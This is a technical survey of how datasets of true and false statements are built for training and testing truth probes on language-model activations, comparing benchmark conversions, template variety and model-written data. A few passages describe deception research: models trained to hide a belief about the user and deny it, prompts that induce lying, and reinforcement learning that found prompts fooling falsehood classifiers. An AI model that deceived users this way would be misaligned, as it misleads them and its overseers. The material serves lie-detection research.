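The gain of 15 to 20 points probably overstates the value of variety, because TruthfulQA, with its popular misconceptions, is an unusual dataset to start from. Two further experiments are more convincing. In the first, accuracy generally rose as the researchers increased the number of training tasks to 14. In the second, which used all 41 datasets, ten examples from each (410 in total) worked about as well as 800 from each (up to 32,800 in total), so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the benefit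 of adding tasks.

Even with this much variety, adding training examples from the test datasets still raised logistic regression's score from 69 to 79 per cent. More than half of the increase came from the two summarisation datasets.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of wording, because adding a dataset changes the prompt template, the facts and the method of producing falsehoods all at once. The 41 datasets used to train a probe contain many wordings, but they do not state the same fact in more than one wording.

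*Probing the Geometry of Truth* provides some evidence that a narrow dataset can be enough. It trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using only the simple affirmative and negated statements from Bürger and colleagues' six topics. The probes transferred to question-answer pairs from TriviaQA and from MMLU, which tests expert knowledge. On MMLU they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, even though the clean, simple statements were in a different format. Harder training material may be why a probe trained only on TruthfulQA did so badly, though the probes here may also have benefited from a newer model.

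The practical benefit was modest. About 55 per cent of the model's own TriviaQA answers were correct. The probe accepted 80 per cent of the answers, and 64 per cent of those were correct. These figures imply that it rejected only 35 per cent of the wrong answers and 7 per cent of the right ones.

### More wordings or more facts

A simple model shows what a builder can expect from each. Suppose that every wording shifts the learned truth direction by a random amount with variance d², every fact by an amount with variance s², and every combination of the two by an amount with variance e². If the dataset has F facts, each in K wordings, the expected squared error of the average direction is

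d²/K + s²/F + e²/(KF).

With one template, adding facts reduces the last two terms but not d². If d² = 1 and s² = e² = 100, the error is 1.27 with one template and 748 facts, the number of cities in Marks and Tegmark's set. Doubling the dataset by adding facts reduces the error to 1.13, while doubling it by writing the same facts in a second template reduces it to 0.70. With only 50 facts, however, the error starts at 5, and doubling the facts reduces it to 3, while adding a second template reduces it to 3.5.

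The calculation assumes that the wordings shift the direction independently. "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" and "Baghdad is a city in Iraq" probably shift it in mostly the same way, so the second adds little. If all the templates are affirmative, they also share the polarity-dependent part of the direction, and averaging over more of them won't remove it.

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of wordings and the number of facts separately for a truth probe. Ten examples per dataset have been enough, which fits the model because it suggests that a probe needs few facts of each kind. In the closest direct comparison, von Klinski and colleagues trained their final probe by adding a new topic (chemical symbols) and a new question format to the chat probe's training data. AUROC on the role-play answers rose from 0.899 to 0.980, and the gain came from the question format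 rather than the topic. But those questions were designed to separate truth from obedience, which ordinary paraphrases would not do.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) varies the number of templates, although it trains language models instead of probes. Performance and robustness improved as the average number of templates per dataset rose from one to 6.3, but each increase helped less than the one before. With only one template, none of the researchers' criteria for choosing it was as stable as picking one at random.

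A dataset builder who has several hundred facts in one template would therefore probably gain more from adding a few templates than from adding another thousand facts. The new templates should differ in ways that could mislead the probe, such as whether the claim is negated, whether it is phrased as a statement or a question, and whether any text follows it.

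## Turning question-answering and fact-checking benchmarks into statements

Researchers who want more varied facts than a table can supply often use existing benchmarks, which contain thousands of questions or claims on many subjects, along with an answer key. But most benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions, so researchers first have to turn each question and its answers into true or false statements.

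### One question in three formats

One question in MMLU, a test of expert knowledge, asks for US GDP per person in 1850, in 2011 prices. The options are about $300, $3,000, $8,000 and $15,000, and $3,000 is correct. Joining the question to the correct option gives a true item, and joining it to any other gives a false one. The table shows three ways to do this.

| Format | True item | False item | Last token |
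|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative sentence | "In 2011 prices, US GDP per person in 1850 was about $3,000." | "... was about $8,000." | Full stop |
| Question and answer side by side | The question, then "About $3,000" | The question, then "About $8,000" | End of the answer |
| Question, options and letter | The question, all four options, then "B" | The same text, then "C" | The letter |

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* gives MMLU answers as letters, so the probe reads an activation over a letter that has no meaning until the model matches it to an option. Keeping all four options would make only a quarter of the items true, so the researchers kept the correct option and one wrong one for each question. With 50 questions from each of 57 subjects, this gives 5,700 items, half of them true.

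Converting questions into declarative sentences takes the most work. A simple program can rewrite "What is the capital of France?", but an option such as "all of the above" doesn't produce a usable sentence, and a question about which option is *not* a mammal adds a negation. Placing the answer after the question avoids the rewriting but can leave awkward text. In one TriviaQA prompt in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, the question is where in England Judi Dench was born, and the answer is "york", in lower case. Questions like this also have several acceptable answers. A program that only compares strings would reject "Heworth", the part of York where Dench was born.

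A wrong option does not always make a false sentence, because many questions only require picking the best answer. In one question from COPA, a test of causal reasoning, a man broke his toe, and the two possible causes are that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. "The man broke his toe because he got a hole in his sock" is unlikely, but nothing in the question makes it false.

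Marks and Tegmark object to the side-by-side format for another reason. They restrict truth to declarative factual statements and say that "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. Neither the question nor the name asserts anything. "France" is a correct answer to this question and a wrong answer to others, so they classify such items as correct question answering, which they treat as separate from truth.

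This is a strict view, since a person who answers "France" has surely claimed that Paris is in France. Dataset builders need to know whether the model represents question-answer pairs and plain statements in the same way. A probe trained on question-answer pairs could learn to detect whether an answer fits its question, or whether the model would give that answer, and such a probe might not work on plain statements.

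### Contrast pairs from ten datasets

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, converted ten datasets into pairs of opposite answers. The datasets cover product and film reviews, news topics, story endings, yes/no questions and other tasks. For the review "I loved this movie", the prompt asks whether the sentiment is positive or negative. One version ends in "positive" and the other in "negative", so exactly one is correct. Where a dataset has more than two labels, as with news topics, their code pairs the correct label with a randomly chosen wrong one and shuffles their order in the prompt.

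They used 8 to 13 prompts per dataset and up to 1,000 items from each, with balanced labels. The pairs supply the training signal for contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that a linear probe assigns to the two versions being true, the method minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 would minimise it. The second term penalises this. The total loss is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

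Averaged over five models, this probe was 71.2 per cent accurate, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test items. T0's own answers were 90.5 per cent accurate. Such overlap can also distort a truth probe. If a model's training data included a question with its correct answer, only the true item is familiar, so a probe can succeed by detecting familiarity. Rewriting the items as new sentences should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

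Burns and colleagues also trained the probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Training on Amazon reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8 per cent, slightly higher than training and testing on the same dataset. They take this as evidence that models may have a task-independent representation of truth. But the method does not determine which end of its direction means "true", and the evaluation uses whichever end gives the higher accuracy on each test set. A probe that was right on reviews and inverted on news topics would therefore count as a successful transfer. They also subtracted each dataset's average activations separately, which removes differences between datasets that would make a probe less accurate in use.

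In an additional experiment, they replaced the question with a declarative sentence that had the label in the middle, "The following movie review expresses a [label] sentiment", and put the review after it. A version of the DeBERTa model reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the roughly 94 per cent with the original question format. The format evidently made little difference there, but the experiment used only one sentiment dataset, and the DeBERTa model in the question-format test had additional training.

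### TruthfulQA and answers written to mislead

Benchmark authors often write wrong options to tempt someone who doesn't know the answer. TruthfulQA is an extreme case because its wrong answers draw on popular misconceptions. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) turned TruthfulQA into training data for probes. The 817 questions have an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers each, and placing each answer after its question gave 5,918 labelled pairs.

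"Inference-Time Intervention" trained a separate linear probe on the output of every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in LLaMA-7B. The best probe was 83.3 per cent accurate on held-out question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. The paper compares this with 50 per cent for random guessing, but the average numbers of true and false answers per question imply that only about 44 per cent of the pairs are true, so labelling everything false would score about 56 per cent. The 83.3 per cent is also slightly optimistic because the best probe was chosen from about a thousand using the same validation data.

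The way Li and colleagues split the data is a bigger concern. They assigned individual question-answer pairs to training and validation at random, in a 4:1 ratio. With about seven pairs per question, nearly every question in the validation set also appears in the training set with other answers. Many true answers to the same question are close paraphrases, so a probe can classify a held-out answer correctly because that answer resembles one from training. Keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the split would prevent this.

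TruthfulQA also counts "I have no comment" as a true answer to some questions. This makes sense for a benchmark that penalises false claims, but the answer contains no claim about the world. A probe trained on question-answer pairs that include it can learn to associate caution with truth, especially because the false answers tend to be confidently stated myths.

There is evidence that the directions influence the model's answers and don't just reflect the labels. When Li and colleagues shifted the activations of a few attention heads along these directions while Alpaca was answering, its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Gains on three other benchmarks were smaller. Li and colleagues stress that TruthfulQA covers only one aspect of truth, avoiding common misconceptions.

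### CounterFact's completed prompts

CounterFact needs less rewriting because its prompts are already the beginnings of statements. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to test whether a fact stored in a model could be changed. Each of its 21,919 records has a subject, a relation, the correct value and a false one that the experimenter tries to insert. One edit makes the model treat Pierre Curie's field as medicine instead of physics.

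Marks and Tegmark converted the records as follows:

1. Keep a record only if its prompt and value form a complete sentence.
2. Complete the prompt once with the correct value and once with the suggested false one.
3. Add a full stop.

This kept about 73 per cent of the records and produced 31,960 statements, in 15,980 pairs. One of the true statements is "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish." Every prompt appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so the subject and the wording don't predict whether a statement is true.

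Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test model edits and wanted those edits to be hard to make, so they chose false values to which the model gave low scores compared with the correct ones. That is sensible for testing edits, but it strengthens the link between truth and probable text. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the false value than to the true one in 22.2 per cent of the test records, and GPT-J did so in 16.3 per cent. Picking the more probable statement of each pair would therefore give the right answer about 78 per cent of the time with GPT-2 XL and 84 per cent with GPT-J. A truth probe needs to be compared with these figures as well as with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

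CounterFact also includes relations with more than one correct value. For example, Rudbeck, a 17th-century Swedish scholar, wrote in Latin as well as Swedish, so if the suggested false value were "Latin", the statement labelled false would be true. Marks and Tegmark classed CounterFact as uncurated data and used it only for testing. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction in which representations of city statements vary most also separated true from false statements in such uncurated sets, so it is unlikely to represent a feature specific to cities.

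### Claims that come with a source

Fact-checking datasets already consist of claims, so only their labels need converting. For FEVER, the obvious rule is to treat supported claims as true and refuted claims as false, and to drop those for which the passage does not give enough information. A dropped claim may well be true, because its label means only that the passage neither supports nor refutes it.

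This dependence on a passage was one reason Azaria and Mitchell rejected FEVER. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to some claims more than others. If the passage is accurate and the claim names its subject in full, a supported claim is true whether or not the reader has seen the passage. Someone building a dataset could keep such claims and discard those that depend on context or on the date of the source. They could also sort the claims by topic, which Azaria and Mitchell found lacking in FEVER, though this would take more work than starting from a table.

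CREAK, which Onoe, Zhang, Choi and Durrett published in 2021, does not use passages. It contains about 13,000 claims that people wrote about named entities and labelled true or false. Many combine a fact with common sense, such as the claim that Harry Potter can teach classes on how to fly on a broomstick. To judge it, a model has to know that Potter flies well and infer that skilled people can teach. A probe may fail on this claim because the model did not make that inference. The claim is also true only in fiction. Marks and Tegmark, who had a different aim, mention CREAK as an example of work that measures how well models judge challenging claims.

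Another option is to keep the source text in the prompt. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* did this with SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and XSum (news summaries). On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements generally worked on all three. Here "true" means that the source supports the answer, which is different from the answer being factually correct. But science passages usually agree with the facts, so success on SciQ doesn't show which of the two properties the probe detects. Testing the probe on passages that contradict well-known facts would distinguish them.

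A further problem with the XSum test is that the true and false summaries have different kinds of writer. The researchers took true summaries written by journalists from the original dataset, and false ones written by summarising programs from a collection of those programs' errors. The probes had not trained on these summaries, so they cannot have learned this difference in authorship from them, but a probe that responded to fluent or probable text would still score well. The test would be fairer if the true and false summaries came from the same program.

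### From simple statements to questions

Transfer tests are the best way to tell whether a probe treats converted benchmarks like ordinary statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on simple statements did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. The amount of data can't explain this, because 70% of each dataset is 3,990 MMLU items and about 4,400 affirmative and negated statements. A more likely reason is that the simple statements have clearer labels and concern facts the model knows. Many MMLU questions are too hard for an 8-billion-parameter model, and wrong options it can't recognise as wrong add noise to the training data.

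Putting solved examples before the question generally raised the probes' accuracy. Accuracy was almost the same whether all five examples were correct or the last three were wrong. The probes therefore seem to respond to the final answer rather than to the general reliability of the text before it.

Poulis and colleagues report weaker transfer to MMLU and TriviaQA than to negated and compound statements. They suggest that the wider range of subjects, ambiguous questions or harder tasks could be responsible. Converted benchmarks are also harder for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, such probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.98 on unaltered text across three converted benchmarks and Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, which were near the top of the range. So a low score on a converted benchmark isn't necessarily a failure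 of transfer.

### Different tasks, different directions

Other results from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict the idea of a shared truth direction. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven question-answering and maths datasets. Probes transferred among three general-knowledge datasets, but much less well to or from biology and maths. On Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The most similar pair, from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, was above 0.7.

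More varied training data did not solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on six datasets and tested on a seventh did substantially worse than probes trained on the seventh. With the usual cut-off, the six-dataset probes labelled an average of 34 per cent of the wrong answers as true, and only 52 per cent of the right ones. Small neural networks did no better than linear probes on the same data.

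*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower cosine similarities between directions from school science questions, MMLU biology questions, and TruthfulQA. In five models, no pair had a similarity above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17.

"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for some of these figures. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activations would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Suppose that each task's direction is the sum of a shared part with length g and a task-specific part with length s, and that all these parts are perpendicular. The cosine between two tasks is then

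g² / (g² + s²).

At a cosine of 0.31, the shared part would be √0.31, or 56 per cent, as long as each direction. At 0.5, it would be 71 per cent as long. A probe that found the shared part perfectly would still miss the task-specific part, which would explain why training on six other datasets helps but does not match training on the target. Errors in estimating the directions also lower the cosine. The values near zero in *Correctness Is a Direction* suggest a much smaller shared part.

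The labels also differ. Azizian and colleagues had the model answer each question and used another language model to judge whether the answer was correct. Poulis and colleagues distinguish the correctness of a model's own answer from the truth of a statement it reads. A model may recognise a wrong option supplied by a researcher as false, but when it produces a wrong answer itself, it often does so because it doesn't know the right one, and the activations then contain no clear sign of falsehood. A probe trained on such answers may learn to detect uncertainty, which could look different in arithmetic and biology questions.

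This distinction also helps explain the results in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. Its MMLU items use options from the benchmark, while its TriviaQA items use answers sampled from the model, and the probe rejected only about a third of the wrong TriviaQA answers. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. None of these studies ran a cleaner comparison, which would use the same questions to test a probe on both supplied wrong answers and the model's own mistakes, with each answer written both as a declarative sentence and beside its question.

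## Statements written by language models

Builders of truth datasets can ask a language model for true and false statements, in which case the request determines each label, or they can let a model write freely and have someone label the result. Azaria and Mitchell used both methods in 2023. ChatGPT wrote their sentences about science, and OPT-6.7B, one of the models they probed, wrote a separate test set.

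Asking a language model to write statements takes little effort, and it covers facts that don't fit in a table, such as what causes the tides. Labelling a model's own sentences takes more work, but they are closer to the text a truth probe would judge in use, and the false ones are mistakes the model actually made.

### ChatGPT's facts and their opposites

Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for "scientific facts that are well known to humans" and got answers such as "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain." To get false statements, they then asked for the opposite of each fact, which for this one was "The sky is often clear when it's going to rain." Two people checked the statements, and Azaria and Mitchell removed any that either checker questioned, leaving 612.

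Replacing a word with its opposite does not always negate a statement. If "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" is true, "The sky is not often cloudy when it's going to rain" must be false. The version with "often clear" could still be true, because the sky might often be cloudy before rain and also often be clear, so someone has to check that version against the facts. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* reverses the truth of these facts by inserting "not", which determines the label but also changes the polarity.

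The opposite of a statement can also differ from it in more than one place. "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density" presumably began as a statement that ice floats because of its lower density. The false version is coherent, since denser things do sink, so a probe can't reject it just for having mismatched parts. In this respect it is a better false statement than the one made by swapping rows, which described a whale as having a termite-eater's snout.

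Swapping rows balances words better than having ChatGPT write the statements. A country that ends a false statement about one city also ends true statements about others, but nothing ensures that "clear" or "sinks" appears equally often in ChatGPT's true and false statements. Each such word is probably too rare to matter much in a set of 612. A general pattern, such as more absolute words in the false statements, would matter more. Garg did not test wording-only classifiers on this set, so it is unknown whether or how much the wording reveals which statements are true.

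A leak could do little harm when Azaria and Mitchell tested on the scientific facts, because they had trained the probes only on the other five topics, so the probes could not have learned patterns in ChatGPT's writing. It is a bigger concern for researchers who train on these facts, who also need to keep each fact and its opposite on the same side of the train/test split. Some statements no longer have their opposites in the dataset, however, and the version with 561 statements must contain at least one unpaired statement because the total is odd.

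### Sentences continued by OPT-6.7B

For the second dataset, Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7B a true statement that was not in their collection and had it generate the next sentence, always choosing the most probable next word. They discarded sentences that made no factual claim, such as "I'm not familiar with the Japanese versions of the games." Three people labelled the remaining 245 after searching the web, and they agreed almost completely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.96). The majority label was "true" for 48.6 per cent of the sentences.

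Azaria and Mitchell trained the probes on all six topics of the original collection, but not on any of the generated sentences. The table gives averages over 14 training runs. For the last two columns, they used 30 per cent of the generated sentences to choose a new threshold and tested on the rest.

| Layer of OPT-6.7B | Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | AUROC | Chosen threshold | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
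| 16 | 56% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 65% |
| 20 | 60% | 0.72 | 0.91 | 66% |
| 24 | 61% | 0.74 | 0.88 | 70% |
| 28 | 64% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 71% |
| Last | 62% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 71% |

Azaria and Mitchell had expected better results, because a model's own sentences should resemble its training data. They suggest that the results fell short because the sentences were open-ended. Unlike a filled template, a free sentence may be neither clearly true nor clearly false, even if people agree on a label. All three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. The judges also marked "Brink is a river" as false, though a brink can be a river bank.

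At the usual threshold, the probes labelled about 70 per cent of the sentences as true, so Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the probes label anything plausible as true. If the 70 per cent applies to the layer 28 probe, its 64 per cent accuracy implies that it labelled about 85 per cent of the true sentences and 56 per cent of the false ones as true. Azaria and Mitchell also defend a higher threshold on practical grounds, because they consider it better to flag a true sentence than to promote a false one.

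Plausibility seems to explain the shift better than vague truth values do. The false training statements were mostly random swaps, while OPT's errors were the words to which it assigned the highest probability. A probe that partly tracks probability would score all of OPT's sentences too high. A classifier trained on BERT's sentence representations needed an even higher threshold, 0.94, and reached only 57 per cent accuracy with it, so the shift is not specific to OPT's activations.

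Moving the threshold corrects only some of the errors. If the scores in both classes are bell-shaped with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.76 limits accuracy to about 69 per cent, so the 71 per cent at layer 28 is about the best any threshold could achieve. The remaining errors come from false sentences that score above true ones.

Servedio and colleagues repeated the test and got similar accuracies, 56 to 64 per cent at the usual threshold and 65 to 73 per cent at a chosen threshold. In both studies the last layers did best, whereas layer 20 had been best on the original topics. Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for this difference. Choosing the layer on templated statements would therefore have meant using a worse one for the model's own text.

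### Answers the model gets right half the time

Servedio and colleagues also built a much larger set of model-written sentences, 4,978 from LLaMA-2-7B and 5,242 from OPT-6.7B. For each TriviaQA question, they showed the model ten examples of answers in full sentences and sampled ten answers. GPT-4o mini compared each answer with the known answer and labelled it correct or incorrect. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. For example, LLaMA-2-7B wrote both "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere."

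This procedure produces equal numbers of true and false statements about the same subject, in the model's own words, without a template. Servedio and colleagues trained probes on questions from all but one of 14 quiz websites and tested them on the remaining site. Average accuracy was only 56 to 59 per cent for both models, depending on the layer, and choosing a better threshold did not help. Probes trained on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements also generalised poorly to these answers.

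Servedio and colleagues conclude that current probes are inadequate for judging a model's own output in realistic conditions. They interpret the mixture of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model has some knowledge of the fact but tends to hallucinate. It could equally mean that the model is guessing between two names, in which case even an ideal probe would find little. The filter selects the questions on which the model is least consistent, so 59 per cent probably understates a probe's performance on the model's ordinary answers.

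### Language models as labellers

GPT-4o mini had the known answer in front of it, which makes labelling fairly easy. Labelling from memory is riskier. When Azaria and Mitchell asked the GPT-4 of March 2023 to label the 245 OPT sentences, it agreed with the human judges on 84.4 per cent of them. Newer models would surely do better, but the example is useful for showing what errors do to a test. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a probe with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

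½ + (1 − 2e)(a − ½).

With e = 0.156, a probe that is really 71 per cent accurate would appear 64 per cent accurate, and a perfect probe would score 84 per cent.

Labelling errors that are not random can raise a probe's score. If the labelling model and the probed model learned the same misconception from similar text, the label and the activations will agree on it, and the test will count the probe's mistake as correct. Asking a model to write true statements creates the same problem, because it returns statements that it treats as true, whether or not they are. Such labels may be acceptable for detecting what a model believes, but not for detecting what is true. Human labels avoid this problem, as in CommonClaim, which contains 20,000 statements that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled.

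### Repetition and variety

*Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023), a paper on negation, includes an early comparison of model-written and template-built data. The researchers extended a set of 18 sentence pairs, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". They built 770 pairs from a template and lists of categories, and generated 750 with GPT-3, using an instruction and four examples in each prompt. They tested which word a model predicts at the end of each sentence and did not train truth probes, but their comparison also applies to truth datasets.

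GPT-3 produced 63 different category words, compared with 23 from the template, for about $30. However, 62.5 per cent of the negation data it generated were duplicates. In the finished set, the most common category, "animal", appeared three times as often as the least common, "tree", whereas the ratio between the most and least common categories in the template set was 1.5. The researchers had to clean the output by hand, and for a companion set about who did what to whom, they discarded about two thirds of it.

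Shivagunde and colleagues also asked two people to complete 100 sentences from each set with one word. Their answers matched the expected word 45.5 per cent of the time for GPT-3's sentences and 58.5 per cent for the template's. GPT-3's sentences seem to have had less predictable answers, but a mismatch is not necessarily an error, because some sentences have more than one correct answer. A robin, for example, is both a bird and an animal.

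Exact duplicates are easy to delete, but paraphrases of the same popular fact are harder to find and can end up on both sides of a train/test split. Prompting for well-known facts makes this overlap more likely, though the probed model is also more likely to know those facts. A builder who generates statements from a table can control how well known the subjects are. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* samples the subjects of its truth statements by level of fame so that famous ones don't dominate.

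### Style marks in the true and false classes

A model that knows which label it is writing for may write differently for each one. Claude did this when *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* used it to write pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, for a dataset about harm instead of truth. Claude was instructed to keep as many words as possible the same. In one pair, a request about printing passable "twenty pound" notes at home becomes one about "stage money" notes.

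While Claude was writing, a program counted the words that appeared on only one side of a pair. Once a word's imbalance reached 30 pairs, the program listed it so that later pairs could use it on the other side. Even so, the imbalance for "never" reached 13,896 pairs towards the harmful side, and the imbalance for "own" reached 14,815 towards the harmless side. Further edits reduced these figures to 7,377 and 5,988, each less than 1.5 per cent of the roughly 523,000 pairs in the set. An imbalance of this size gives a classifier only a weak clue, but a classifier can combine many weak clues.

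For the truth dataset, the same researchers used a table and one handwritten template for each of 37 relations, and no model wrote or labelled a sentence. The wording is less varied as a result, but each label comes from a table lookup.

Garg measured how much the marks in model-written text depend on the writer. The data came from a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users of a given age, gender, education or social status. The study's best probes predicted these attributes from a model's activations with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. Garg's classifiers, which used only the words, reached 92 to 98 per cent. The table shows how the classifiers performed when the writer of the test conversations changed.

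| Attribute | Trained and tested on GPT-3.5 | Trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat | Trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 93% | 88% |
| Gender | 95% | 77% | 76% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% | 90% |

Garg concludes that part of the cue is the writing model's style. That part looks small, because the last two columns, which give the fair comparison, differ by only one to seven points. Most of what the classifiers learned from GPT-3.5's conversations also worked on Llama-2-Chat's, so a builder who tests for style marks by switching to another writing model could miss those that the two models share. These conversations were also written to make the attribute visible, which would not be true of a set of true and false statements.

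### Datasets written by newer models

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* used a single prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate its extra sets of true and false statements. The prompt's only quality requirement was that each statement be self-contained. Some of the statements are conditionals or claims hedged with words such as "probably", which would be hard to draw from a table. One of the eleven sets was a control with no facts. The description of the procedure mentions no check of the labels.

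Wrong true/false labels would do little damage in that study, because its probes were trained on labels for whether the model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest. The researchers also left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would not detect whether it was true. The choice of training set explained 2.5 per cent of the variation in the probes' scores on Gemma 2 9B and 4.5 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B, while the wording of the instructions explained about 71 per cent on both. These figures are little guide to how much the choice of facts matters for a truth probe, because a truth probe depends on the content that this design hides.

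Cooney and colleagues used Claude 4.6 Opus to filter the questions for a test set called Varied Deception, removing TriviaQA questions whose listed answer was wrong or not the only correct one. The model under study then answered each remaining question twice, once with a prompt that encourages honesty and once with a prompt that encourages lying. The researchers kept a question only if the model also answered it correctly under a neutral prompt. The test set contains about 5,000 answers, produced with 64 prompts of each kind.

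The neutral prompt provides some evidence that the model knows the fact, though it can't rule out a lucky guess. That evidence is missing when a model gets a question right only half the time. Cooney and colleagues also warn that a model prompted to play a role may sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its answer is not a lie. They therefore use the set mainly to compare detectors. The set would need changes before it could be used to train a truth probe, because the prompts that encourage lying coincide with the false answers, and a probe could learn to detect the prompt.

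For a harder test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, using about 2,000 questions per model from Claude 4.7 Opus and answers that GPT-5.5 had edited. One type of model treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To check that the model held this belief, they looked for it in the model's written reasoning and in its behavior on other tasks, such as whether it chose feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. These checks can confirm only beliefs that show up somewhere in what the model writes, so, as they acknowledge, the test covers only lies that are detectable in at least one setting.

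## Human-labelled claims and the label "neither"

Sentences that a language model writes freely can be hard to label as true or false. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* while looking for prompts that make GPT-3 produce falsehoods. They needed a text classifier to recognise falsehoods during the search, so they had people label the 20,000 GPT-3 statements in CommonClaim to train one.

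They prompted GPT-3 with openings such as "A weird fact:" and "A general-knowledge fact:", then discarded the 15 per cent of the output that least resembled factual claims. They also used simple rules to remove sentences containing pronouns or numbers. For variety, they grouped similar sentences into clusters and drew evenly from each. Two contractors who had passed a six-question test labelled each statement independently.

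The contractors judged statements by common knowledge. A statement was true if a typical adult would find it accurate, and false if a typical adult would find it inaccurate or misleading. "Neither" covered several kinds of sentence:

- opinions ("New York City is a wonderful city.")
- vague claims ("Rice is a healthier grain than wheat.")
- claims without context ("Customers enjoy the new system.")
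- facts that few people know ("The world's smallest mammal is the bumblebee bat.")
- sentence fragments

This standard produces some odd labels. "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" counts as true because many people believe it. The statement that the blue whale is the largest animal that has ever lived counts as "neither" because the annotators did not consider it common knowledge.

### What the two-label version leaves out

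Marks and Tegmark kept only statements that both annotators had labelled true or both had labelled false. They then removed surplus true statements to balance the classes, which left 4,450 statements. If they kept every statement that both annotators had labelled false, there were 2,225 of these. With the shares that Casper and colleagues published, this number is enough to estimate how often each pair of labels occurred.

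| The two annotators' labels | Estimated share | Label in CommonClaim | In the 4,450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | 43% | True | About a quarter of them |
| False, false | 11% | False | All |
| True, neither | 17% | True | None |
| False, neither | 11% | False | None |
| Neither, neither | 6% | Neither | None |
| True, false | 12% | Neither | None |

The two rows that pair "neither" with another label add up to 28 per cent, which matches the published 27.7, so the estimates are probably close. They show that CommonClaim's "neither" label mostly records disagreement between annotators. In about two thirds of these cases, one annotator chose "true" and the other "false". Both annotators chose "neither" for only about 6 per cent of all statements.

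Dropping the disputed statements removes opinions and vague claims, which is sensible for a test of factual truth. But it also removes obscure but true statements, such as the one about the bumblebee bat. People readily recognise the remaining true statements as true, so the subset is poorly suited to distinguishing truth from common belief. A misconception also stays in the subset if both annotators share it.

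Some of the remaining statements are ambiguous, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is labelled "true". Marks and Tegmark used the set only for testing.

Casper and colleagues found some evidence that a classifier needs a third label. They trained one classifier on CommonClaim and another on CREAK, whose claims are all either true or false. They then used reinforcement learning to find prompts whose completions the classifier would label false. With the CREAK classifier, the prompts produced toxic or nonsensical text, and the classifier labelled 95 per cent of the completions false. With the CommonClaim classifier, the completions were about politics and included topics associated with misinformation. Casper and colleagues attribute this result partly to the "neither" label.

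However, adding the third label was not enough on its own to stop nonsense from fooling the classifiers. The researchers had ChatGPT-3.5-turbo label the same 20,000 statements using the same three options. It agreed with the human labels on only 54 per cent of them and chose "neither" for 38 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the human data. Classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels were again easy to fool with nonsense.

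### Facts that no model could know

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead use "neither" for statements that a model lacks the knowledge to judge. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, false if that knowledge gives enough support to its negation, and "neither" otherwise. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is factually false, but it may be "neither" for a model that never encountered Bissau in training.

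A statement can be "neither" in one sense but not the other. Annotators labelled a statement about the blue whale "neither", though most language models surely have information about the animal. A small model may have no information about a rare drug, even though a database records the drug's approved use. Pooling "neither" statements from CommonClaim with statements about facts missing from the model would therefore give a probe a class whose members have little in common.

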